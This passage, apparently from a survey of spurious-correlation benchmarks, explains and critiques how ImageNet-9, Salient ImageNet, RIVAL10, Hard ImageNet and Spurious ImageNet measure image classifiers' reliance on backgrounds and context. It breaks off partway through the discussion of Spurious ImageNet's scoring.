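Selecting existing photographs leaves an object's size and pose uncontrolled. ImageNet-9 avoids this by keeping the object's pixels and changing the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built it in *Noise or Signal* to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. The correlation between object and background comes from ImageNet, and nobody set its strength, so it is more natural than the one in Waterbirds. But most versions of the test set contain edited images, and the most important versions contain composites.

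### One photograph in eight versions

Xiao's team merged 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used broad classes because too few ImageNet photographs have a box drawn around the object. They kept only photographs with exactly one box, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. A larger training set, IN-9L, also includes photographs without boxes and has about four times as many images.

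The team cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that finds an object's outline from a rough starting box. They removed each object from its background by covering it with tiled copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside the box. They avoided programs that generate the missing part of a picture, since one might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and removed the worst cut-outs.

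The last column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that Xiao's team trained on IN-9L, with its ordinary backgrounds.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0 |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled background in its place | Unchanged | 43.6 |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8 |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1 |
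| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2 |

### The background gap

The background gap, which Xiao's team call the BG-gap, is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random ones. For the network in the table, it is

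$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand}) = 89.9 - 75.6 = 14.3 \text{ points}$$

On 4,050 test images, this means about 579 fewer correct answers when the background no longer fits the class.

Accuracy is 20.7 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but part of that drop comes from the editing. GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background, which may cause errors even when the new background suits the object. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, and accuracy on them drops by 6.4 points. If the effects of the editing and of the background's class simply add up, the 14.3-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is due to the background's class. Wang and Lu match the two versions explicitly by pairing Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of the same cut-out, so that the object's pixels, position and scale are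 identical in both.

The effects of pasting probably don't cancel completely. A rim of blue water around a fish is hard to see against another photograph of water but obvious on a lawn, so pasting may reduce accuracy more in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same. The 6.4 points also include the accuracy lost by swapping one suitable background for another, such as an aquarium for an angler's boat.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured more directly how much pasting itself hurts classifiers' accuracy, using photographs from COCO. Li cut out 800 objects and pasted each one back onto its own surroundings. For 18 of 20 ImageNet classifiers, the number of correct answers changed by no more than eight. On a second set of 800 objects, this held for only 14 of the 20. Careful pasting does little net damage to most classifiers' accuracy, but some classifiers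 are more sensitive to it. Li used COCO's object masks, which are probably cleaner than GrabCut's outlines, so the damage in ImageNet-9 may well be greater.

Papers also describe Mixed-Rand differently. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), which compares networks trained on real and generated images, describes the backgrounds as coming from a different class than the object. Xiao defines them as coming from a random class, which would be the object's own class about one time in nine. In that case, the 14.3-point gap slightly understates how much a wrong background lowers accuracy, and dividing it by 8/9 gives about 16 points. With Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from another class, the difference from Mixed-Same is 18.7 points.

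### Classifying without the object

The network in the table classified 43.6% of the images correctly when a tiled background covered the object, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Xiao's team also trained a network only on images with the object covered in this way. It reached 50.3% on new images of the same kind and 49.1% on the original photographs.

Part of this success may come from the size of the covered area, which reveals roughly how large the object was. To estimate how much this clue helps, the team tested networks trained only on objects. One trained on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%. The clue's effect is therefore fairly small, and most of the 43.6% seems to come from the scenery.

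Xiao's team estimated how often a network needs the background, as opposed to merely being able to use it. They took a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set of original images and counted the photographs it classified correctly as a whole but got wrong in Mixed-Rand. They concluded that it needed the background for about 35% of the test images, which is probably too high. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the original photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the net loss therefore occurred even with backgrounds of the correct class, and pasting the object onto a new background is a likely cause of that part.

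### Hostile backgrounds

Mixed-Rand uses one random background per object. Xiao's team also searched for the most misleading background. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network classify the image as the background's class. Some backgrounds had this effect on many objects. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

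The 87.5% is a worst-case figure rather than an error rate. An object counted toward it if any one of the many backgrounds available to the search fooled the network. The same kind of network still classified about three quarters of the Mixed-Rand images correctly, and most insect backgrounds rarely fooled it. Because the 87.5% comes from backgrounds chosen to fool one particular network, it can't be used to compare networks on the same images.

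Li's experiment comes closer to a fixed hostile test. It assigned each of eight object labels a different background label, such as trucks on the sea, and used 20 classifiers to find the assignment with the lowest accuracy. Li then tested that assignment on classifiers and photographs not used to find it. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, mean accuracy was 50.3% over random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one.

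Most of that 6.6-point drop came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On the photographs used for the search, putting airplanes in front of buildings lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by only four. An average over random backgrounds, such as accuracy on Mixed-Rand, can hide differences this large.

### How the gap differs between networks

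In 2020, networks trained on IN-9L had gaps of 13 to 22 points, and networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. They were also somewhat better at classifying images from the background alone, so they could still use background information.

The gaps are easier to interpret beside the two accuracies behind them. All the networks below are ResNet-50s that Xiao's team tested.

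| Training | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-9 images | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| IN-9L | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 48.5 | 53.3 | −4.8 |
| Mixed-Same | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.0 |

The ImageNet network's gap is less than half the IN-9L network's, mainly because the ImageNet network is less accurate on same-class backgrounds. The two are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. Training on Mixed-Same, where every background fits the class, gives the largest gap in the table. Training on Mixed-Rand removes the gap, but accuracy on the original photographs is 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after training on the originals. A network with a gap near zero can therefore still be mediocre on every version.

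A network with a negative gap can also depend on backgrounds. In Mixed-Next, every background belongs to the wrong class, so for the network trained on it, same-class backgrounds led to errors.

Xiao's team could not explain why training on all of ImageNet gives smaller gaps. To test whether finer distinctions force a network to rely on the object, they trained on the same images with either nine or 144 classes. The finer labels narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. They also report that more training data hardly narrowed it, but in their full results the gap was 20.2 points with the original training set and 14.3 with IN-9L, which has four times as many images.

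How researchers score the networks may also affect the results. An ImageNet network has 1,000 output classes, 630 of which lie outside ImageNet-9's nine broad classes. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tested 24 such networks on ImageNet-9 and added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class. The "dog" class contains 116 ImageNet classes and "fish" only 16, so a network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 would give dogs 11.6% and fish 1.6%, even with no evidence for either.

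Later comparisons have varied the training images or the training method. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* found that networks trained on generated images were about as biased towards the background as a strong network trained on real photographs, and rated all of them very robust to background changes. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of vision transformer in three ways on about 92 million captioned images. Their own method trains the model to predict a caption's representation from its image's representation, and vice versa. They report that this made the model more robust to backgrounds than two standard methods, which train it to tell matching captions from mismatched ones.

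### SubpopBench's ImageNetBG

Yang and colleagues turned ImageNet-9 into one of SubpopBench's twelve datasets and called it ImageNetBG. It has 183,006 training images, 7,200 validation images and 4,050 test images, divided equally among the nine classes. Nobody has labelled the backgrounds, so it has no groups in the usual sense. (*ImageNet-BG*, with a hyphen, is a different dataset. *ImageNet-BG* (2025) contains 434,121 images sorted by quality, background and class.)

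Later papers leave some doubt about which test images the dataset uses. Bell and colleagues also call the dataset "IN-9L Original", which suggests photographs with their own backgrounds. But Yang's appendix says that the training images are IN-9L with its backgrounds and the test images are Mixed-Rand. The number of images doesn't resolve this, because the Original version also has 4,050 test images.

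The scores support Yang's description. ERM reached 76.8% on its worst class. The IN-9L network averaged 96.3% on the original photographs, so if the test used those, one class would have to fall almost 20 points below the average. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with Bell's finding that ImageNetBG scores barely differ between groups or methods. On Mixed-Rand, the IN-9L and ImageNet networks averaged about 76%, close to ERM's score. The test set is therefore Mixed-Rand, and "Original" presumably refers to the training images. Bell's team followed Yang's procedure and report the same best score, 78.2% for CRT, so they seem to have used the same test.

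ImageNetBG has no background labels, so SubpopBench treats each class as a group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest of the nine class accuracies. A fish in front of water and a fish in front of grass are in the same group, so the score does not compare usual backgrounds with unusual ones. If a network relied equally on the background for every class, all nine accuracies would fall together and no class would stand out.

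The training methods also lose the information they were designed to use, so GroupDRO can shift weight only between classes and DFR can balance its data only by class. Since the classes are already equal in size, reweighting them changes nothing. ERM and three methods that reweight classes all score 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

Yang's team list attribute generalization as the only difficulty in ImageNetBG, because the test backgrounds are absent from training. This is debatable, since the backgrounds come from photographs of the same nine classes, so the kinds of scenery are familiar even if many of the combinations are new. The team define a spurious correlation as one that is present in the training data and absent from the test data. IN-9L and Mixed-Rand appear to fit that definition, but nobody can calculate how strong the correlation is without background labels.

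SubpopBench also leaves out Mixed-Same, the control for pasting. A method could raise its ImageNetBG score by handling rough edges better, even if it relied on the background as much as before. Testing the same networks on Mixed-Same too would separate the two effects without requiring background labels.

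## Salient ImageNet and Hard ImageNet: marking which regions belong to the object

ImageNet-9 treats everything outside the object as one background, so it can show that a network uses the background but not which part of it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) marked regions of ordinary ImageNet photographs as part of the object or as something that tends to appear with it. Researchers can then disturb one kind of region at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. Two later datasets from the same university, RIVAL10 and Hard ImageNet, use outlines drawn by people.

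### From neurons to masks

Outlining every possible cue by hand would take a lot of work, and someone would first have to guess which cues matter. Singla and Feizi instead used a ResNet-50 to find candidate cues. They chose one with adversarial training, which means training on images slightly altered to cause mistakes, because the neurons of such a network often respond to things people can recognise, such as a beak or a stretch of water.

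The layer before the network's final output has 2,048 neurons. To find the ones that matter most for class i, Singla and Feizi gave each neuron j a score:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \cdot w_{i,j}$$

Here r̄_j(i) is neuron j's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and w_ij is the weight connecting the neuron to that class. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the class's output on average. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each class.

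Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers said whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose either a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core.

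Singla and Feizi then extended each judgement to more images. For every neuron, they took the 65 images from the class's training set that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class. They used the neuron's activation map for each image as a soft mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. To check the masks, workers compared the five images with the strongest activation among the 65 with the five weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps showed the same thing.

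This first version covered 232 classes and 52,521 images. Of its 1,160 class-neuron pairs, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes.

### Drakes and water

To test how much a network depends on a region, Singla and Feizi add random noise to it:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The image is x, the mask is m, and z holds a random number for every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ = 0.25, a pixel whose mask value is 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.225, while a pixel with a mask value near 0 hardly changes. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because ImageNet networks have not been trained on images with black patches. Mild noise also leaves the content visible, which matters when a mask is slightly inaccurate.

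An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. These figures are consistent with sets of 65 photographs, in which 41.5 points is 27 images and 4.6 points is three.

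Each neuron has its own set of 65 photographs, which makes the comparison less direct. The images with the most prominent water may well be those with the smallest ducks. A large region also receives more noise in total than a small one. Singla and Feizi checked whether this mattered by comparing regions with a similar average amount of noise, and found similar trends.

Drakes are also an unusually strong case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is loose, since a class needs only one such pair among its five neurons. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, which is still a poor result for networks meant to recognise the object.

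### All 1,000 classes

For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) had workers judge five neurons for each of the other 768 classes. The full dataset has 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 4,370 core and 630 spurious. At least one of the five neurons is spurious for 357 classes, and all five are spurious for 15. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski".

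The figure of 357 classes is probably too low, because the study examined only five neurons per class. In the first 232 classes, spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than among the top three, so examining more neurons per class would presumably have found more spurious ones.

Singla and colleagues also extended each judgement to 260 images instead of 65. Workers confirmed that the masks showed the same feature throughout for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The spurious rate is lower than the first study's 95%, perhaps because a neuron's weaker activations are less consistent.

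That check covered only about a fifth of the released masks. Salient ImageNet's web page, *Instance-wise soft segmentation masks for core and spurious features*, lists 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for each of the dataset's 1,281,167 images, whether or not the neuron responded strongly to the image. The check covered the top 260 images for each of 5,000 pairs, or 1.3 million masks.

### RIVAL10 and relative foreground sensitivity

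The masks in RIVAL10 come from people rather than a network. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) paid workers to outline the whole object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, along with any of 18 attributes that appeared, such as beaks, wheels and floppy ears. The photographs come from 20 ImageNet classes, which the team merged into ten: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck.

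With these outlines, the team could add noise to the object alone or to the background alone. They measured the difference with a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

Here a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that mean accuracy, so the score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

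Suppose a network gets 60% right with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. Its mean accuracy is 0.70 and its RFS is 0.20 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.33. A second network that tolerates noise better might score 90% and 95%. Its gap is five points, but its RFS is also 0.05 / (2 × 0.075) = 0.33. Without the denominator, the second network would seem to depend much less on the object merely because noise hardly affects it.

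All the networks scored above 90% on RIVAL10 after the team retrained their last layers, but their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest average RFS, which surprised the team because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to weakness against adversarial attacks. SimCLR, which trains on unlabelled images, had the next lowest. For ships and birds, the networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. In photographs chosen to show such failures, the networks focused on water and coasts for ships, and on twigs and branches for birds.

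Singla and colleagues adapted RFS for Salient ImageNet, partly to fix problems with their group's earlier measure, which tested core and spurious regions on different photographs and used core and spurious masks that sometimes overlapped. The new measure, relative core sensitivity (RCS), applies the RFS formula only to images with a core mask. It widens each mask, because the masks often miss part of the object, and treats everything outside the widened mask as non-core.

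Singla's team measured 42 pretrained networks this way. Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, which agrees with the RIVAL10 results. Vision transformers averaged 0.23, and convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, averaged 0.41. The comparison is less clear on RIVAL10, where the RFS of transformers was sometimes below that of ResNets under weak noise but rose as the noise grew stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Singla's team used a single, fairly low noise level, so their ranking of the two families might not hold at higher ones.

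Two networks with similar accuracy on clean images can also differ considerably in accuracy when the object's surroundings are altered. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean images but 9.2 points apart when Singla's team added noise outside the core regions.

### Core risk minimization

The masks can also guide training. Core risk minimization (CoRM), which Singla and colleagues proposed with the enlarged dataset, changes ERM so that the network has to classify images with noise everywhere except on the core features:

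$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x + z\odot(1-c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The noise is strongest where the core mask c is 0 and absent where c is 1. If no mask is available, setting c to 1 everywhere removes the noise and leaves ordinary ERM.

In practice, the team drew one random noise pattern per image and left the noise out of about half the training batches, because constant noise lowered accuracy on clean images. They combined this with saliency regularization, a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to small changes in non-core pixels. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Salient ImageNet four times with each method:

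| | Clean images (%) | Noise outside the core (%) | Noise on the core (%) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 | 0.624 |
| Noise only | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 | 0.692 |
| Saliency regularization only | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 0.633 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 | 0.759 |

The combination raised accuracy under non-core noise by 11.8 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the test adds the same type of noise used in training, in roughly the same places, so the networks may have learned to ignore noise there rather than scenery. Saliency regularization, which uses no noise in training, gained only 2.4 points by itself. A test on photographs with changed backgrounds would be better evidence that CoRM reduces reliance on context.

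### Hard ImageNet

Salient ImageNet had no core masks for 15 classes, because workers had judged all five neurons for each class spurious. These classes became Hard ImageNet. They are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel.

For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) hired workers to outline the objects in 19,097 training and 750 validation photographs. Workers first had to pass a drawing test. Five workers outlined the objects in each validation image, and a majority vote determined whether each pixel belonged to an object.

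The team then hid the object by filling its outline with grey, filling the whole box around it with grey, or covering that box with a neighbouring piece of the photograph. The last two methods also hide the object's shape. The team tested a ResNet-50 and a DeiT, a vision transformer trained with strong data augmentation. The DeiT chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes and still gave the original label to more than half the images under all three treatments, several times the rate for the RIVAL10 classes.

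The team also retrained each network's last layer to choose among only the 15 classes, using ordinary training, CoRM, DFR, or CoRM and DFR together. To build DFR's balanced data, they ranked each class's training images by how strongly the class's five spurious neurons responded, and took the top and bottom 100.

| Accuracy (%) | Nothing hidden | Object grey | Box grey | Box tiled | RFS at σ = 0.25 |
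|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ordinary | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 | −0.19 |
| DeiT, CoRM | 96.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 0.02 |
| DeiT, DFR | 96.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | −0.20 |
| DeiT, both | 96.5 | 82.4 | 77.0 | 77.8 | −0.10 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.9 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, DFR | 94.4 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 | −0.27 |
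| ResNet-50, both | 91.3 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 63.9 | −0.23 |

In the three columns with hidden objects, a lower score suggests less reliance on the surroundings, and random guessing would score about 7%. The high scores are partly due to the choice of classes. With only 15 options, a swimming pool narrows the likely answers mostly to "swimming cap" and "snorkel", and snow suggests a dog sled or skis. As with ImageNet-9's background-only images, the scores show that a network can use the surroundings, but not that it needs them.

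The negative RFS values are more direct evidence of reliance on context, because they mean that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object. Part of this effect comes from the objects being small, since equal noise on every pixel puts much more total noise on the background. When the team fixed the total amount of noise instead, the retrained networks had about the same RFS on Hard ImageNet as on RIVAL10 at low noise levels.

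Neither CoRM nor DFR changed the results much. The paper claims that they improve every measure, but on the ResNet-50, DFR made RFS worse and CoRM slightly raised accuracy with the object greyed out. Combining them lowered the ResNet-50's scores on images with the object hidden by three to six points, but accuracy on intact images also fell by three. The clearest gain came from DFR on the DeiT, where accuracy without the object fell by about three points, or some 24 of the 750 images, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. These experiments changed only the last layer, so training a whole network with the outlines might achieve more.

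### Small objects and corners

Hard ImageNet objects fill less of the image than RIVAL10 objects and are less often centered. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet test images resizes each photograph and keeps the central square, which sometimes removes the object completely and leaves the network with only the context.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested the effects of size and position directly in *Corner Cases*. They cut out the rectangular box around each object and used a program to fill the hole with plausible scenery. They then pasted the box back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its original background or one from another photograph. The resulting dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, has 12 groups for each ImageNet class.

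These are the accuracies of a pretrained ResNet-50, which scores 80.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Share of the image filled by the box | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| 9/64 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 1/4 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |

Changing the background lowers the score by 34 points when the object is smallest and in the centre, but by about 17 points when it is largest. Moving the object to the corner has a much smaller effect. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the box around the object fills about half the picture on average, so even the largest objects here are smaller than usual.

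The images are less realistic than those in Waterbirds because each object keeps a rectangle of its original surroundings. The columns with the object's own background partly control for this, as Mixed-Same does in ImageNet-9. A more basic problem is that when the box fills a sixteenth of the image, the rest shows scenery from another class. If the network predicts something in that scenery, the benchmark counts the answer as wrong, even though it may be a fair description of the picture.

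Stronger data augmentation didn't solve the problem. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy at every object size when the object was in the corner of another background. Results on RIVAL10 suggest something similar, since the heavily augmented DeiTs had a much lower RFS than transformers trained on more data.

Fatima and colleagues then compared three training methods, all starting from the pretrained ResNet-50. For each class, the training set has 320 images from four easy groups, which show medium or large objects on their own backgrounds, and 80 from the other eight groups. The hard groups show small or medium objects on other backgrounds.

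| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 65.4 | 48.5 | 16.5 |
| ERM | 74.8 | 66.7 | 57.6 |
| JTT | 60.9 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| DFR | 72.5 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
| ERM, equal numbers from all groups | 75.1 | 68.5 | 62.2 |

(The last row averages the team's results for the separate groups.)

ERM alone brought most of the improvement, although only a fifth of its training images came from outside the easy groups. DFR gained two more points on the hard groups and lost one or two elsewhere. JTT was 11 points behind ERM here, although it beat ERM on both Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals. ERM with balanced groups did best in every column, but comparing it with the specialised methods is not quite fair, because it was trained on more of the rare kinds of image than they were.

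### Masks, noise and grey patches

A single network proposed Salient ImageNet's masks, so a cue that this network doesn't use gets no mask, even if other networks rely on it. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet, the type with the lowest foreground sensitivity in RIVAL10. The share of its top five neurons that are spurious, 12.6%, may therefore be higher than in an ordinary network. Hard ImageNet has hand-drawn outlines, but its 15 classes were still chosen using the same network's neurons.

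There is fairly good evidence that the cues affect more than one network. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested classifiers on Spurious ImageNet, a set of real photographs that contain a cue but not the object. Cues found with an adversarially trained network also misled other ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that the cues come mainly from the training data. But their relative importance may vary between models. *SpurLens* (2025) had GPT-4 list 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then measured their effects on five models that process both images and text. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the cue with the largest effect was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third, and reeds for the other two.

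Using noise is harder to defend. Singla and colleagues reason that noise in a region the network doesn't use should have no effect, so a loss of accuracy shows that the network does use the region. But the loss doesn't show how the network uses it. Noise on water might remove evidence for "drake", or the network might process it like the texture of another class. Grey patches make this problem worse, and the Hard ImageNet paper acknowledges that they make images unlike those the networks were trained on.

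Hard ImageNet ranks its images by the strength of their spurious cues, which allows a test on unedited photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 was much less accurate on images with weak cues, such as snorkels without people or water, than on images with strong ones. However, the weak-cue images could be difficult for other reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint.

### Context as evidence

Singla and colleagues give an example in which relying on context is useful. The glare of a flame can hide a matchstick almost completely, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there. The flame still counts as spurious in Salient ImageNet because it isn't part of the stick.

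Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue generally against treating such links as harmful. A person may recognise a particular dog mainly by its owners, or a partly hidden bear by its habitat. Such cues improve predictions as long as they appear with each label as often in deployment as in training. A mask therefore can't show whether a cue is harmful, because that depends on where people will use the classifier.

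RCOR classifies both the whole image and crops around the objects that a detector finds. The detector gives each crop a score w for how clearly it shows an object, and the classifier gives the crop's top label a confidence p. RCOR picks the crop with the largest product w·p. It uses that crop's label if the product exceeds w₁·p_full, where w₁ is the highest detector score in the image and p_full is the confidence for the whole image. Otherwise, it uses the whole image's label. For example, if the chosen crop has w = 0.8 and p = 0.9, its product is 0.72. If w₁ = 0.8 and p_full = 0.7, the whole image scores 0.56, so RCOR uses the crop's label.

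ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and SigLIP2 matches images with text. FungiTastic is a collection of fungus photographs, and ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that people selected because classifiers got them wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole image | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Hard ImageNet, SigLIP2 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| FungiTastic, ConvNeXt | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
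| ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| Spawrious, ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Waterbirds (worst group), ResNet-50 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 |

Cropping away the context lowers accuracy on Hard ImageNet and FungiTastic, where the usual surroundings are informative, and raises it on the other three. Fungi grow in particular habitats, for example, so the forest floor helps identify a mushroom. The detector's mistakes also contribute to the losses. Janouskova and colleagues tested Hard ImageNet with the detector told which object to look for, which a real system couldn't know in advance. The combined method was then 0.8 or 4.1 points more accurate than using the whole image, depending on the version.

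Some of the gains from cropping also have little to do with removing context. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints, object crops raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 13.6 points, and keeping only the centre of each picture raised it by 11.8. Most of the improvement probably came from enlarging the object, which fits the results for small objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, object crops raised accuracy by 19.6 points and central crops by only 3.4, so finding the right object mattered much more.

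The combined method keeps most of the benefit of context but also some of the risk. On Spawrious, where the test backgrounds are misleading, it scores 4.5 points lower than the object crop because it still uses the whole-image prediction when the confidence of that prediction is high enough.

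## Spurious ImageNet and CounterAnimal: photographs chosen to expose one cue

Adding noise or grey patches to a photograph may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested. Spurious ImageNet and CounterAnimal avoid this by using unedited photographs, and neither changes how the network is trained. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of things that often appear with an object, but without the object itself, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds. CounterAnimal shows each animal on two backgrounds, one easy for a particular model and the other hard. Researchers chose the photographs in both tests partly by the errors of particular models, which affects how to interpret other models' scores.

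### Finding cues that work alone

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet for *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looking for cues strong enough to trigger a class by themselves. Using a feeder as some evidence for a hummingbird may do little harm, but the team call the cue harmful if the network predicts "hummingbird" when there is only a feeder. Ordinary test accuracy can miss this fault because a test set may contain no photographs of feeders without hummingbirds.

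Like Singla and Feizi, they examined the neurons just before the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

φ(x) is the vector of neuron activations for image x, and w_k contains the neurons' weights for class k. ψ_k(x) therefore lists how much each neuron adds to the class's output, f_k(x). Principal component analysis finds the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most across the class's training images. Component l adds α_l(x) to the output.

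Looking for variation helps find cues that appear in only part of a class. For example, a feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and another 15% show part of one. Singla and Feizi's method, which picks single neurons with a high average contribution, had missed the feeder cue.

For each of the 128 components that varied most, Neuhaus's team altered a plain grey image to make α_l as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If such an image looked like a feeder without a bird, the feeder was probably enough by itself. A researcher then checked that the five training photographs with the highest α_l all showed the feeder, and that heatmaps pointed to it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person's check, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.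 (Salient ImageNet has more, but its criterion is looser.)

The team chose 100 of these cues, each for a different class, and collected 75 photographs per cue from OpenImages, a set of nine million pictures. They ranked the pictures by α_l and kept a picture only if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers still predicted the class.

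Because of the second condition, the 7,500 photographs can't show how often a classifier mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird. A stricter search for illustrations gives a rough idea. Among the 625 top-ranked pictures that the first network had labelled "hummingbird", 77 contained no hummingbird, yet the other three classifiers gave them the same label. Many of these 77 showed red flowers instead of feeders, so a single component can cover more than one cue.

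### The spurious score

A classifier that ignores the cue should give the class a low probability on these photographs and a high one on photographs of the real object. Neuhaus's team measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the share of pairs that the classifier puts in the right order:

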